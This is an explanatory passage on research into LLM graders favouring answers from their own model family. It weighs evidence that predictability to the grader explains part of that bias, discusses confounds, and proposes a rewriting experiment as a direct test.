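Graders may give higher marks to text they can easily predict. To test this, Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the grader assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the grader's own model family and 25% for others.

Answers that were more probable than their rivals also received more support. When the researchers added this advantage to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, the chance of winning would fall from about 57% to 53%.

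We would expect this pattern if graders judged by familiarity, but a common cause could also produce it. Suppose a grader and another model from its family learned from the same well-organised explanations. The other model's explanations would be predictable to the grader, which might also have learned to favour good organisation. Predictable explanations would then get more support even if predictability had no influence on the verdict. Predictable answers may also be better, for example because they contain fewer odd mistakes. In this type of statistical model, adding another variable can shrink a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons, so the 61% isn't the share of the effect that familiarity causes.

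Even if familiarity influences verdicts, the grader could be judging an answer by its overall resemblance to texts from the grader's training, or by a single wrong attribute, its predictability. A broad measure of how similar the grader's and the candidate's writing were in meaning and style didn't predict the grader's support for the candidate. That is some evidence against a simple preference for similar text, but the measure could have missed details such as lists and headings, and the rewriting experiment in *Preference Leakage* suggests that formatting matters.

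A direct test would be to rewrite answers so that they are more or less predictable to the grader but people still rate them equally good. If the grader's verdicts changed with predictability, familiarity would be a cause of those verdicts.
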